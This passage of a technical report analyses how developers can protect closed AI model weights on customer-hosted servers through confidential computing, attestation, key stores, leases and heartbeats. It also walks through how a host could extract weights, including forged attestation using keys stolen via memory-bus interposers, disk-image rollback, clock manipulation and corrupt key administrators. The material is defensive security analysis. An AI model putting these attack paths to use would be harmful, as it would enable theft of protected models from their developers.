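| Wrapping key | Key store | Encrypts the stored model key | Key store |
| CPU attestation key | Intel's protected signing program | Signs the CPU's report | Inside that program |
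| GPU identity keys | NVIDIA, during manufacture | Prove that each GPU's report is genuine | One in each GPU |
| Memory key | CPU | Encrypts the CVM's private memory | CPU |
| Certificate key | CVM | Identifies the CVM to the key store and the hospital's applications | CVM |
| Connection keys | The two ends of each connection | Encrypt the model key, requests and answers on the network | The two ends |
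| CPU–GPU session keys | Driver and GPU | Encrypt data between CPU and GPU | CVM and GPU |
| GPU link keys | Presumably the GPUs | Encrypt data between GPUs | Presumably the GPUs |

The developer signs the guest image with the image-signing key and encrypts the 600 GB file with the model key. It registers the approved measurements with the verifier and uploads the model key to the key store, which encrypts it under its wrapping key. The hospital then downloads the encrypted file, which takes 80 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but can't read it without the model key.

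The hospital's staff start the CVM, and the CPU creates the memory key. The driver and each GPU agree on a set of session keys, since separate channels and directions use different ones. CENSUS counted 44 keys in use on a single H100. Inside the CVM, the attestation software creates the certificate key, receives a nonce from the verifier and collects the reports. The CPU attestation key signs one report, and the GPU identity keys let the verifier check the others.

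If everything matches, Fortanix's verifier issues a certificate for the CVM. The key store checks the certificate and the release policy, unwraps the model key and sends it over an encrypted connection. One processor core would take about 43 seconds to decrypt the file at 13.9 GB a second, the limit Asad and Grunseid give for one core. Several cores could do it faster, though the drives might not read the file fast enough.

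The CVM then re-encrypts the weights with the session keys and sends 75 GB to each GPU. Based on Asad and Grunseid's transfer tests, this would take about 7.5 seconds if all eight GPUs load at once. Their paper also gives a speed of 3.5 GB a second, at which it would take about 21 seconds. The download takes far longer in either case.

When the weights are in place, the CVM opens its endpoint. A doctor's question arrives encrypted with the connection keys. The CVM decrypts it, re-encrypts it with the session keys, and passes it to the GPUs. The GPUs encrypt the intermediate results they exchange with the link keys while computing the answer, and the CVM encrypts the answer before returning it to the doctor.

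## Verifying machines that are seldom or never online

The hospital in that example has to reach Fortanix's cloud every time its server restarts. A ship, a mine or a classified laboratory may be online for only a few hours a month, or never. A device or person at the site then has to make the decisions that the developer's services would otherwise make remotely, and the host controls the site.

### What stops working offline

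While a machine is offline, the developer can't send it a nonce, the random number that proves an attestation report is new. A verifier at the site can send one instead, but then only whoever runs the verifier can be sure the report is new. If the developer receives a copy a month later, it can't tell when the machine produced the report.

The verifier also needs current data from the chip makers. To check a GPU, it needs NVIDIA's reference values, which come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, and the status of the GPU's certificates. It looks up the status through OCSP, a standard protocol for checking whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. A verifier that runs locally still needs this data. The program in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the measurements itself but gets both kinds of data from NVIDIA's online services. Intel likewise explains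 that a local GPU verifier replaces only the call to NVIDIA's attestation service.

Updates are also harder, because the reference values for new firmware have to reach the site before the host installs it. Until the values arrive, the site keeps running the old firmware, including any flaws that researchers have published since it was installed.

When a machine is offline, the developer's most serious loss is the ability to refuse the next key release. In NVIDIA's design, disabling the key stops the model at its next startup, but only if the key store has received the developer's instruction to disable it. At an offline site, the host controls which messages get in.

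### A verifier and key store on the site

The developer can put both the verifier and the key store in the customer's building, next to the GPU server. NVIDIA's design already puts the key store there, even when the site has a connection. With a local verifier, the model can restart without outside help, and checks can run as often as anyone likes. In NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*, which covers software for training a shared model across several organisations, the sample settings repeat attestation every 120 seconds. Each token expires after 100 seconds, so none lasts until the next check.

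NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design for closed models claims that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" on a customer's premises. If the key store is in the same building, this is true only if the customer can neither read the key nor get the store to release it to the wrong machine.

Hardware can deal with the first danger. Fortanix describes its key store as a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer built to hold keys. In *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, Jaiswal (2026) writes for Fortanix that the keys stay inside a boundary the customer "cannot access or influence". The boundary meets Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-2, which requires a module to erase its unencrypted keys when someone opens its cover.

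An HSM doesn't protect the release policy, however, so someone who can edit the policy can obtain the keys without breaking into the module. NVIDIA concedes that its design doesn't protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. In the FLARE guide, the administrator changes the rules with a script and an authentication key stored in an ordinary file. Anyone who has that authentication key can decide which machines the key broker releases keys to. The broker can't update individual rules, so every change replaces the entire rule file.

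Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application* shows a less obvious way the customer can gain control. After attestation, Fortanix's verifier issues certificates from a particular certificate authority, which the developer's key store has to recognise. The customer downloads the authority's certificate from its account and sends it to the developer, who loads it into the key store. The developer should confirm with Fortanix that this is the right certificate, because a customer who substituted its own authority could vouch for any machine. If the verifier runs on the customer's premises, its signing key needs as much protection from the customer's administrators as the model key does.

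NVIDIA's *Deployment Pattern* leaves the review of reference values and key-store governance to "the security team", presumably the customer's. NVIDIA also tells each deployment to record who owns the verifier and key broker. A developer should insist on more than this record, and could require its own approval for every policy change and run the verifier in a separate CVM that it attests at installation. The separate CVM needn't cost much, since NVIDIA notes that Fortanix's attestation and policy services can run on regular CPU capacity.

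### Cached certificates and reference data

An on-site verifier needs a local copy of the chip makers' data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises, including for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Fortanix advertises "pre seeded trust bundles" for the same purpose.

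The host can't forge the cached data, because NVIDIA signs it, but the host can keep using an old copy. NVIDIA normally keeps its reference values outside customers' infrastructure to isolate them from "potentially compromised environments", and an on-site cache gives up that separation. If someone extracted a GPU's identity key and NVIDIA revoked the certificate, an online verifier would soon reject the GPU, but an offline one would accept it until its stored revocation status expired.

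How long that is depends partly on the developer. OCSP responses usually carry an expiry date. Responses from NVIDIA's reference-value service contain no caching instructions, according to a wiki page of the IETF (the body that sets many internet standards), so each client applies its own caching rule. The developer should therefore write a maximum age into the key-release policy.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for the Kubernetes version of the design, permits a local cache, but expired data still makes attestation fail, as it does at a connected site. Someone therefore has to bring in fresh data regularly. Secure Boot certificates, which help a machine verify its startup software, also expire. In July 2026, Google added a way to renew them on virtual machines in its portable air-gapped appliance (Google, 2026).

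### A security module from the developer

The developer could set up an HSM in its own offices, load the model key and ship the module separately from the server, instead of relying on the customer's key store. Google similarly ships the disk keys for its appliance separately, on small hardware security devices called YubiKeys, so a thief who intercepts only one shipment can't read the disks. Google does this to protect the customer's data, and customers can put the keys in their own HSM. For closed weights, the developer would keep the HSM's administrator credentials.

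The module could reject any policy change without the developer's signature. The model key would then be in the customer's building, but the developer would keep the signing key that controls the rules. The host would have unlimited unsupervised access to the module. It could also withhold a signed message that tightens the rules, so the module must be designed to stop when no message arrives.

### Leases carried in from outside

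A lease is a signed message permitting a particular machine to run particular software for a fixed period. The key store checks the lease before releasing the key, and the CVM must keep checking it afterwards, because a running model doesn't need the key again.

A courier can bring the lease to the site, as OpenAI has already done with model weights. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage quoted by van der Weij, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. A lease is much less sensitive. It is a small file that contains no secrets and works only on the machine specified in it, so the customer's own staff could carry it without guards.

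Some closed networks also have a one-way link, hardware that lets data in but not out. This is quicker than a courier, but no attestation report can come back through it, so the developer has to renew the lease without knowing the machine's current state and trust the on-site verifier to have checked it.

With either method, the developer controls renewal by keeping the lease-signing key secret. The host can keep running the model until its current lease expires, whatever the developer learns in the meantime. A leaked signing key would let a host renew its own lease indefinitely, so the developer should keep that key in an HSM too.

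### Replacing the server or sending staff

Cirrascale supplies replacement servers to customers whose machines are never online. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that staff unplug and purge the old machine before the new one arrives. A swap can deliver new firmware, certificates and reference values along with a new model, and it lets the developer or its partner inspect the old machine.

Until the swap, however, the secret that unlocks the model has to stay at the site, inside the server or in a module beside it. The host can use the model that whole time and can delay returning the machine.

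A developer can avoid much of this by stationing its own employees at the site. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also includes confidential bare-metal servers for on-premises use. An employee with a laptop could issue a fresh challenge to such a server every morning. This is expensive for one server, and the employee will need the host's permission to enter and may need a security clearance.

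| Substitute | Who holds the deciding secret | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|
| On-site verifier and key store | Whoever administers them | Restarts the developer can't see; with administrator's rights, the power to approve its own software |
| Cached attestation data | Chip makers, who sign it | The chance to keep using outdated data |
| Developer's security module | Developer for the rules; the module for the model key | Unlimited time with the module, and control over which messages reach it |
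| Lease | Developer | Use of the model until the lease ends |
| Replacement server | The server or a module beside it | Use of the model until the swap, which it can delay |

### Clocks and old disk images

A lease that ends on 31 March has no effect if the host can keep setting the machine's clock back to February. Virtual machines usually get the date from the host or a time server on the network. Google's air-gapped appliance has no built-in time server, so customers can connect it to their own. This is convenient for ordinary work, but a customer who controls the clock could also decide when a lease expires.

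Intel and AMD processors can give a CVM a clock-tick counter that the host can't alter, so the CVM can measure how long it has been running. The counter doesn't give the date, though, and after a restart the CVM can't calculate how much of its lease it has used unless it saved a record somewhere.

A CVM could store a record of its lease use on its disk, but the host controls that disk. In the FLARE guide, a CVM's drives are image files in a folder on the host. The host can't read the encrypted system drive, but it can copy the file and restore it later. Suppose a CVM with a 30-day lease records each day it has used. If the host copies the image after the first day and restores it on the thirtieth, the CVM finds a record showing 29 days left. Encryption doesn't reveal this rollback attack because the old record is authentic. A key store has the same weakness if the host can restore a backup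 from before the developer disabled a key.

One defence is a monotonic counter, a number in tamper-resistant hardware that can only increase. Suppose the developer's security module contains such a counter and the lease allows 168 hours (seven days) of running time.

1. Before each hour, the CVM sends the module a nonce and asks it to add one to the count.
2. The module signs the new total together with the nonce, so the host can't pass off an earlier answer as the current one.
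3. The CVM checks the answer and runs the model for another hour by its tick counter.
4. When the total passes 168, the CVM shuts the model down.

Restoring an old disk no longer helps the host, because the count isn't on the disk. The CVM has to record each hour at the start of the hour, or the host could restart the CVM every 59 minutes and no hour would ever be counted. The CVM doesn't need to know the date, but this method limits only running time, so a host that uses the model for 12 hours a day can make a one-week lease last two weeks.

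Challenge and response can limit calendar time instead. The CVM creates a nonce and records its current tick count, and a courier takes the nonce and an attestation report to the developer. The developer checks the report and signs a lease that lasts seven days from when the CVM created the nonce. If the round trip takes two days, five days remain, so the host can't gain time by delaying the courier. The CVM rejects old leases because they contain different nonces. But the CVM loses the nonce in a power cut. Saving it to disk would let the host restore the nonce and its old lease together, so a site that has to keep running after restarts needs protected hardware to store the nonce and keep time.

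A CVM behind an inward one-way link can't send out a nonce. The developer could send it signed time messages instead, and the CVM could stop if its tick counter showed too long a gap between them. The host can hold these messages back but can't forge them, so each one proves only that the date is no earlier than the one in the message. After a restart, the host could replay last month's messages unless the security module stores the latest date it has accepted.

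### How long to tolerate an outage

At a site that is usually online, a heartbeat avoids most of these difficulties, but the developer has to decide how long the model may run without one. Google allows Gemini 30 minutes. Suppose a site's outages last 20 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and longer ones progressively rarer. The share of outages longer than *L* minutes is

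*P*(outage > *L*) = e<sup>−*L*/20</sup>

For a 30-minute limit, this is e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 22 percent. A site with 100 outages a year would have about 22 shutdowns. Under this distribution, an outage that has lasted 30 minutes continues for another 20 minutes on average, so the site would lose about seven and a half hours of service a year, plus the time to restart and reload the model after each shutdown.

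A one-hour limit would reduce the 22 shutdowns to five. Reducing them to one a year would require a limit of 20 × ln 100, or about 92 minutes. The extra hour seems a small concession, because a host attacking the machine has probably been doing so for much longer by the time the developer notices.

A second internet connection would help even more without weakening the limit. If it failed as often as the first, and independently of it, both would be down together for more than 30 minutes only about once in 26 years. Real connections are rarely fully independent, because they may share a cable duct or a power supply. Some outages also last for days, and a site that often has those needs a lease instead of a heartbeat.

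### How quickly the developer can cut off a site

If the developer decides to stop serving a customer, it can stop answering the model's heartbeat, and the model shuts down half an hour later. With a lease, the developer has to wait for it to expire. That takes half the lease's length on average, if each new lease starts when the old one ends and the decision comes at a random time.

| | 30-minute heartbeat | 7-day lease | 90-day lease |
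|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | 30 minutes | 7 days | 90 days |
| Average delay | About 30 minutes | 3.5 days | 45 days |
| Longest loss of contact the model survives | 30 minutes | Up to 7 days | Up to 90 days |
| Deliveries a year for 20 sites | None | About 1,040 | About 80 |

These figures assume that the host can't prolong a lease and that every delivery arrives on time. To allow for late couriers, the developer has to renew early. Replacing a 7-day lease every 5 days lets a courier be 2 days late, but raises the average delay to 4.5 days and the number of deliveries for 20 sites to 1,460.

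The delay is longer still if the developer learns of a problem only from logs that the courier brings back. Suppose the courier collects the logs and leaves the next 90-day lease on the same visit. If misuse starts at a random time, the courier collects the record of it an average of 45 days later. The host then has a new 90-day lease, so the misuse can continue for 135 days on average. If the developer reads the logs before signing the new lease, the average falls to about 45 days. With 7-day leases, it falls from 10.5 days to 3.5. Reading the logs first requires the courier to make two trips or to have a secure line to the developer from somewhere nearby.

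The developer also has to be able to trust the logs. Google's appliance keeps an audit log of system access, which someone has to synchronise manually when a connection is available. Google doesn't require write-once storage for this log. To detect missing entries, a developer that bases renewals on such records would want the CVM to sign them and number them with the security module's counter.

A 90-day lease might be acceptable for an older model at a guarded laboratory that couriers can rarely reach. For a new model at a commercial customer's site, it would let the host keep running the model for up to 90 days after the developer has found a reason to stop it. Seven days seems more reasonable there, but a hospital shouldn't lose its model because snow has delayed a courier. The developer could leave a spare three-day lease in the security module, and the counter would prevent the hospital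 from using it more than once. The hospital could then run the model for at most ten days after the developer decided to stop it, instead of seven.

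## Judging what the host can still reach

Leases and heartbeats work only if the host can't copy the weights out of the machine or fake the attestation reports that renew its permission. Whether the host can do either depends mostly on whether it opens the case. A host that works through software alone can learn a good deal about the model, but on recent, patched hardware it probably can't get the weights unless the developer's own software or key administration fails. On current Intel systems, a host that also attaches equipment to the server's memory can steal the key that signs attestation reports. Researchers have done this with less than $1,000 of equipment.

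### What NVIDIA covers and what it excludes

Under NVIDIA's threat model for closed models, its design should prevent administrators from reading the CVM's memory, thieves from pulling readable weights off a disk, and attackers from attaching standard debugging tools to the running model or extracting keys from the places where virtual machines usually store secrets.

The list of exclusions is longer: side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the inference program, a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service, a malicious guest image, and an application that logs customers' prompts. The last two mainly endanger the customer, since the developer supplies the guest image, while the rest endanger the weights.

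Two of those dangers require no special equipment. The host could exploit a flaw in the inference program, or a corrupt key administrator could approve the host's own software. A host that got into the CVM through such a flaw could probably reach the GPU as well, because the CVM has full rights to configure it, as Gu and colleagues point out.

NVIDIA addresses the risk of a corrupt administrator by separating duties, so that whoever controls key release doesn't administer the host or the virtual machines by default. This separation is hard at a hospital where the same four people look after all the IT equipment.

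### Clues from encrypted traffic

A side channel is an indirect clue to a secret, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Gu and colleagues looked for side channels in the traffic between a CVM and an H100 GPU.

Researchers found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers and queue positions readable. A host can therefore see when the driver sends a command and whether the GPU has processed it. It can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The signals indicating to the driver that the GPU has finished erasing freed memory were also unprotected, so a host could tamper with them.

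The host could also learn a little from timing. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that timed them could estimate how much data was moving.

None of these leaks exposed the weights. However, the weights travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues marked the security of that path as unknown. They reasoned that the software must encrypt large transfers, and concluded in their conference slides that NVIDIA secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". They are probably right, but for the weights this conclusion rests partly on inference. They also tested only a single GPU with older drivers, and NVIDIA, which received the findings in advance, may have fixed some of the leaks.

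The GPU also has control registers, small storage cells that hold its settings. When Gu and colleagues read these registers from the host in confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the fields they read returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 fields are for.

A host can work out some of the model's design without decrypting the weights. The size of the encrypted file gives a rough parameter count, and the speed of the answers narrows it down further. A competitor might find this useful but would still have to train its own model.

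### Side channels and flawed firmware

Researchers have also built tools for watching the CPU side. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* describes a program that lets a host trace which memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, down to single 64-byte cache lines. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for AMD's own SEV-SNP. AMD considers both outside its threat model, although its Zen 5 processors have new features that hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the host.

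How much would this reveal about the weights? A large model reads most of its weights in much the same order whatever their values are, so a record of memory accesses should say more about the model's design than about the numbers in it. The quantity of data also protects the model. Suppose a side channel leaked 1,000 bytes a second, a rate invented for illustration. A one-terabyte model would take

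10<sup>12</sup> bytes / 10<sup>3</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>9</sup> seconds

or about 32 years. The 32-byte key that decrypts the model would take 0.03 seconds. Keys are therefore the more realistic target, and AMD recommends constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret it handles.

Weights aren't completely safe from side channels, though. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Such attacks exploit the way the CPU encrypts its memory, but the weights of a large model only pass through that memory on their way to the GPU. It is unclear whether a similar attack would work on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

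Flaws in the chips' firmware are a more immediate worry. In February, AMD (2026) published a list of vulnerabilities, including one that could let a malicious hypervisor start a migrated CVM on the wrong processor. AMD rated its severity 4.6 out of 10. A developer can deal with such flaws by requiring updated firmware.

Firmware updates may not protect AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed a Milan chip uses to derive its attestation-signing keys. The chip derives a different key for each firmware version, so someone with the seed could presumably sign reports as a fully updated machine. This is the most serious exception to the rule that a host must open the machine to forge a report. Milan dates from 2021, and a developer with valuable weights should refuse to release keys to it.

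### GPU memory is guarded but not encrypted

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) supports the view that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, protected only by access control. The paper says this is because the GPU reads the weights for every step of an answer, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much.

NVIDIA's paper on its first confidential GPU, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), mostly supports them. It describes encryption on the connections into and out of the GPU, a firewall around its memory, and a lock that blocks access to the memory after a reset until the GPU has erased it. Erasing the memory would matter less if its contents were already encrypted. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could explain why some people believe the weights stay encrypted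 in GPU memory. Nertney probably means the keys for moving data between the two.

| GPU generation | Are the weights readable in GPU memory? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | Gu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues agree, and Nertney's description fits |
| Blackwell | Probably | Jain and colleagues say so; Asad and Grunseid say the opposite |
| Rubin | Unknown, best assumed yes | Jain and colleagues discuss Rubin's larger protected area but not its memory encryption |

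In its current threat model, NVIDIA also says the host must not see "decrypted runtime memory", but it doesn't distinguish between generations. A developer planning to use Rubin should ask NVIDIA directly.

If the GPU blocks access to this memory, reading it would probably mean opening the package. Gu and colleagues note that the package's dense wiring and protective layers create a high risk of destroying the chip, and they treat such attacks as out of scope. Jain and colleagues argue that probing or a firmware bypass could still recover the weights from a machine with confidential computing, but they didn't demonstrate this.

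They did demonstrate how useful a copy of GPU memory would be. On L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode, they copied the memory using a known attack and reconstructed 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. This was possible because ordinary serving software stores the weights in long, orderly stretches. Their own program, CloakLM, scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. When it was running, the same attacker couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time.

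CloakLM's shuffling took between 1.5 and 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. The attacker in the test tried orderings one after another, but a cleverer one might match pages by their contents. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who can read the map from each page to its place in memory, though a full copy of the GPU's memory may well include that map. They claim only to make theft harder, which seems fair.

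The links between GPUs are easier to reach than the memory. Nertney's 2023 paper says that the H100 encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, and mentions NVLink. NVIDIA later said that Hopper leaves NVLink traffic readable. The later account is more credible because the 2023 paper came with a warning that early releases might not support everything it described.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

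The CPU's main memory is far more exposed than the GPU's because it comes on removable modules, and anyone who opens the case can reach the connector that carries the data. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types in common use. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the device's cost at under 50 euros. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a single range of $50 to $1,000 covering both Battering RAM and WireTap, so the upper figure is presumably for WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap work to DDR5, which current servers use.

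| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Targets | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Motherboard, plus administrator's rights on AMD | Motherboard | Motherboard and control of the operating system |
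| Method | Redirects memory addresses | Observes encrypted memory | Observes encrypted memory |
| What it obtained | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel; loss of secrecy and integrity on AMD | The means to pose as genuine Intel hardware | Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine; signing keys from a program inside an AMD CVM |

Chuang and colleagues' summary of their attack, TEE.fail, says that on AMD they took keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. This is a serious failure, because a CVM is meant to keep such keys from the host, but it doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's reports. Unmitigated Risk makes a broader claim than their summary supports, that TEE.fail took attestation keys from AMD as well as Intel.

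Cost matters more for this attack than it might for others, because companies that relied on confidential computing often argued that observing a memory bus required a well-equipped laboratory. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their setup using second-hand equipment for less than a hundredth of that. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An outside burglar would struggle to get that control, but a host already has it.

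### Why the encryption failed

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. When the CPU writes a value *P* to address *a* under key *K*, the memory module receives

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

If the CPU writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical. An observer can therefore notice repetitions without decrypting anything, and can learn which ciphertext stands for which value if only a few values are possible.

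The PCIe link to the GPU doesn't have this weakness. According to Nertney, the driver and the GPU encrypt each message with a number *n* that changes every time:

*C* = E(*K*, *n*, *P*)

The same message therefore looks different each time it crosses the link. This blocks Hermes, an older attack that reconstructed neural networks exactly from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

Deterministic encryption probably still hides the weights from someone who only observes the bus. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. At one byte per parameter, each block holds 16 parameters and has 256<sup>16</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. Real weights cluster around zero, which reduces the number of likely values but still leaves too many for an attacker to list. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a forum discussion, quotes the WireTap researchers as conceding that they can't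 decrypt arbitrary memory. They can recover keys because a program processes a key in small pieces that each have few possible values.

Intel's earlier SGX design for PC processors changed the encryption with every write, but according to Chuang and colleagues it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. Serving a large model requires a large memory, so this decision gives closed weights the protected space they need but leaves them with weaker encryption.

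The researchers expect the problem to last. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel maintains that it never promised protection against these physical attacks. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, it says that its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. For Battering RAM, Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which should help against attacks that redirect addresses, but it doesn't claim that the mode stops an attacker who only observes.

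Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the processors concerned and leaves the company's position unchanged.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it patched a different attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while insisting that it didn't have to.

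NVIDIA does not appear to have replied separately to TEE.fail, but it takes the same position in its threat model for closed models. Its earlier goal, set out in Nertney's 2023 paper, was more ambitious. Interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code" under that goal. NVIDIA's own PCIe encryption may well meet it, but protecting DDR memory depended on Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail showed that their encryption falls short.

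### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a leaked page

A page of memory usually contains 4 kilobytes, so a host that read one page of a one-terabyte model would have about one part in 244 million of it. If the host obtained the key that signs attestation reports, it could get the rest.

The host already has the encrypted model on its disk. If it also has a genuine signing key, it can send the verifier a report that describes approved software on a protected chip, even though the request comes from an ordinary program. The signature is valid, so the key broker sends the model key, and the host decrypts the whole file on an unprotected machine. The host then no longer needs the original server, and heartbeats and leases no longer affect it.

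Most of the safeguards in the key-release flow depend on the signature, so they fail together in this case. The thief can sign a new report for every nonce, naming the thief's own end of the encrypted connection.

A host that can forge the CPU's report can also get past the check on the GPU, even though none of these attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip. The verifier relies on software in the CVM to show that the GPU belongs to the same machine, and with a forged CPU report that software may not be running. Chuang and colleagues passed the check by presenting NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running programs without protection.

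They did this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network, with a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model. They did not take a developer's closed weights from a key store. A key broker that accepts any valid Intel report would presumably release the weights' key too, but Google or Fortanix may make additional checks. The question is pressing for Gemini's connected version because the customer owns the server and the documented attestation relies on Intel.

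An attacker could also extract the key from a server they had bought and use it against a developer whose hosts are all honest, provided they had a copy of the encrypted weights and whatever login the key broker requires. The developer might see nothing unusual, because the forged report appears to come from a fully updated machine.

An attacker may not need to forge an attestation report. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that gives every participating machine the same master key. They extracted a private key directly from one protected program and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the attestation keys. A developer that encrypts the same model with one key for all its sites has a similar weakness. Separate keys would at least show which site's key was stolen, though a thief would still need only one copy of the model.

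### Policies that limit a forged report

The verifier can't tell a forged signature from a real one, but it can be choosy about whose signatures it accepts.

| Policy | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only listed CPUs | Keys stolen from any other machine | A key stolen from a listed CPU |
| Match each CPU to its own GPUs | GPU reports borrowed from elsewhere | A host that uses its own GPUs' reports |
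| Reject older processors | Attacks shown only on DDR4 systems or Milan | TEE.fail on current processors |
| Require specific firmware fixes | Flaws the chip maker has patched | New flaws, and forged claims about firmware |
| Allow one key release for each approved restart | Quiet extra requests | A forged request in place of a real one |
| Check for revoked certificates | Keys that someone has reported stolen | Thefts nobody has noticed |

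The list of CPUs helps the most. Chuang and colleagues recommend it, and Intel suggests something similar, that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates that belong to them. A looser policy accepts every genuine chip of the right generation. With the list, a developer with 20 two-processor servers would accept only those servers' 40 chips, so an attacker would have to reach one of them.

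The developer or its partner should record the chips' identities before the servers reach the host. Otherwise the host could register a processor whose key it had already extracted. *TEE Anchor* proposes a broader version of this, in which an organisation endorses the machines it controls, but the endorsement can be trusted only if the organisation is honest.

Limiting key releases also helps the developer detect problems. If the key store receives a second request but the model's uptime shows no restart, something is wrong. The host can fake a crash to explain one extra request, but it would have to do so while the developer was watching. Offline sites lose most of this benefit.

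For firmware, the verifier can require the marker in AMD's reports that shows the December 2025 fix is installed. This check is worth doing because it has no downside, although someone who has stolen AMD's signing secret could claim to have any fix.

None of these policies can detect a host that opens a listed server and steals that server's own key, because reports forged with that key appear to come from an approved CPU at the expected address. The developer therefore also needs tamper protection and location checks.

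### When the guard is the host

Intel and AMD defend their threat models by arguing that server chips belong in guarded data centres, where an attacker can't reach the motherboard to attach anything to it. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical access was "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments.

This argument is strong against outsiders. A large cloud has fences, cameras and records of who enters, and a thief would have to find the right server among thousands. The argument also holds against many insiders, because TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and physical access to the memory module. A careful cloud gives those jobs to different people, so a corrupt technician would need the help of a corrupt administrator.

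Physical security doesn't protect the weights from the host, which employs the guards. Locks and cameras keep out people the host wants to keep out, but if the host's management decides to open a server, the guards will allow it. Faulty memory is also an ordinary reason to open a server, so even an honest guard might not notice anything odd.

How much this matters depends on the site. At Bedrock, AWS probably already holds the keys, so it would have no reason to use an interposer. A specialist host such as CoreWeave could carry out the attack, but it would risk losing nearly all its customers for one model. At Los Alamos, the government hosts o3, and the laboratory's guards protect the model from everyone except the government.

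The argument is weakest when the hardware is on an ordinary customer's premises. The same IT department may run the operating system, replace the memory and control access to the room. The customer can also work on an attack for months, as owners of game consoles have done. The Confidential Computing Consortium wanted attacks by a machine's owner to be uneconomic, but this attack needs less than $1,000 of equipment, which is clearly worth spending when the target is a leading model. The remaining restraints are the contract, the customer's honesty and any physical safeguards the developer has added.

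The table shows what each kind of access gives the host. "Demonstrated" means researchers have published a working attack, "inferred" means the result follows from a published design or attack, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence either way.

| What the host does | Main protection | What it gains | Does it get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ordinary administrator's tools | Encrypted disk and CVM memory | Ciphertext (inferred) | No (inferred) |
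| Watches traffic between CPU and GPU | Encryption that changes with each message | Command headers and timing (demonstrated on H100) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Traces the CVM's memory accesses | Constant-time code, newer processors | Access patterns (demonstrated) | Unknown for large models |
| Exploits a flaw in the inference program | Small, quickly patched guest image | Code running inside the CVM (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
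| Corrupts the key administrator | Separate duties, developer's approval | Approval for its own software (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
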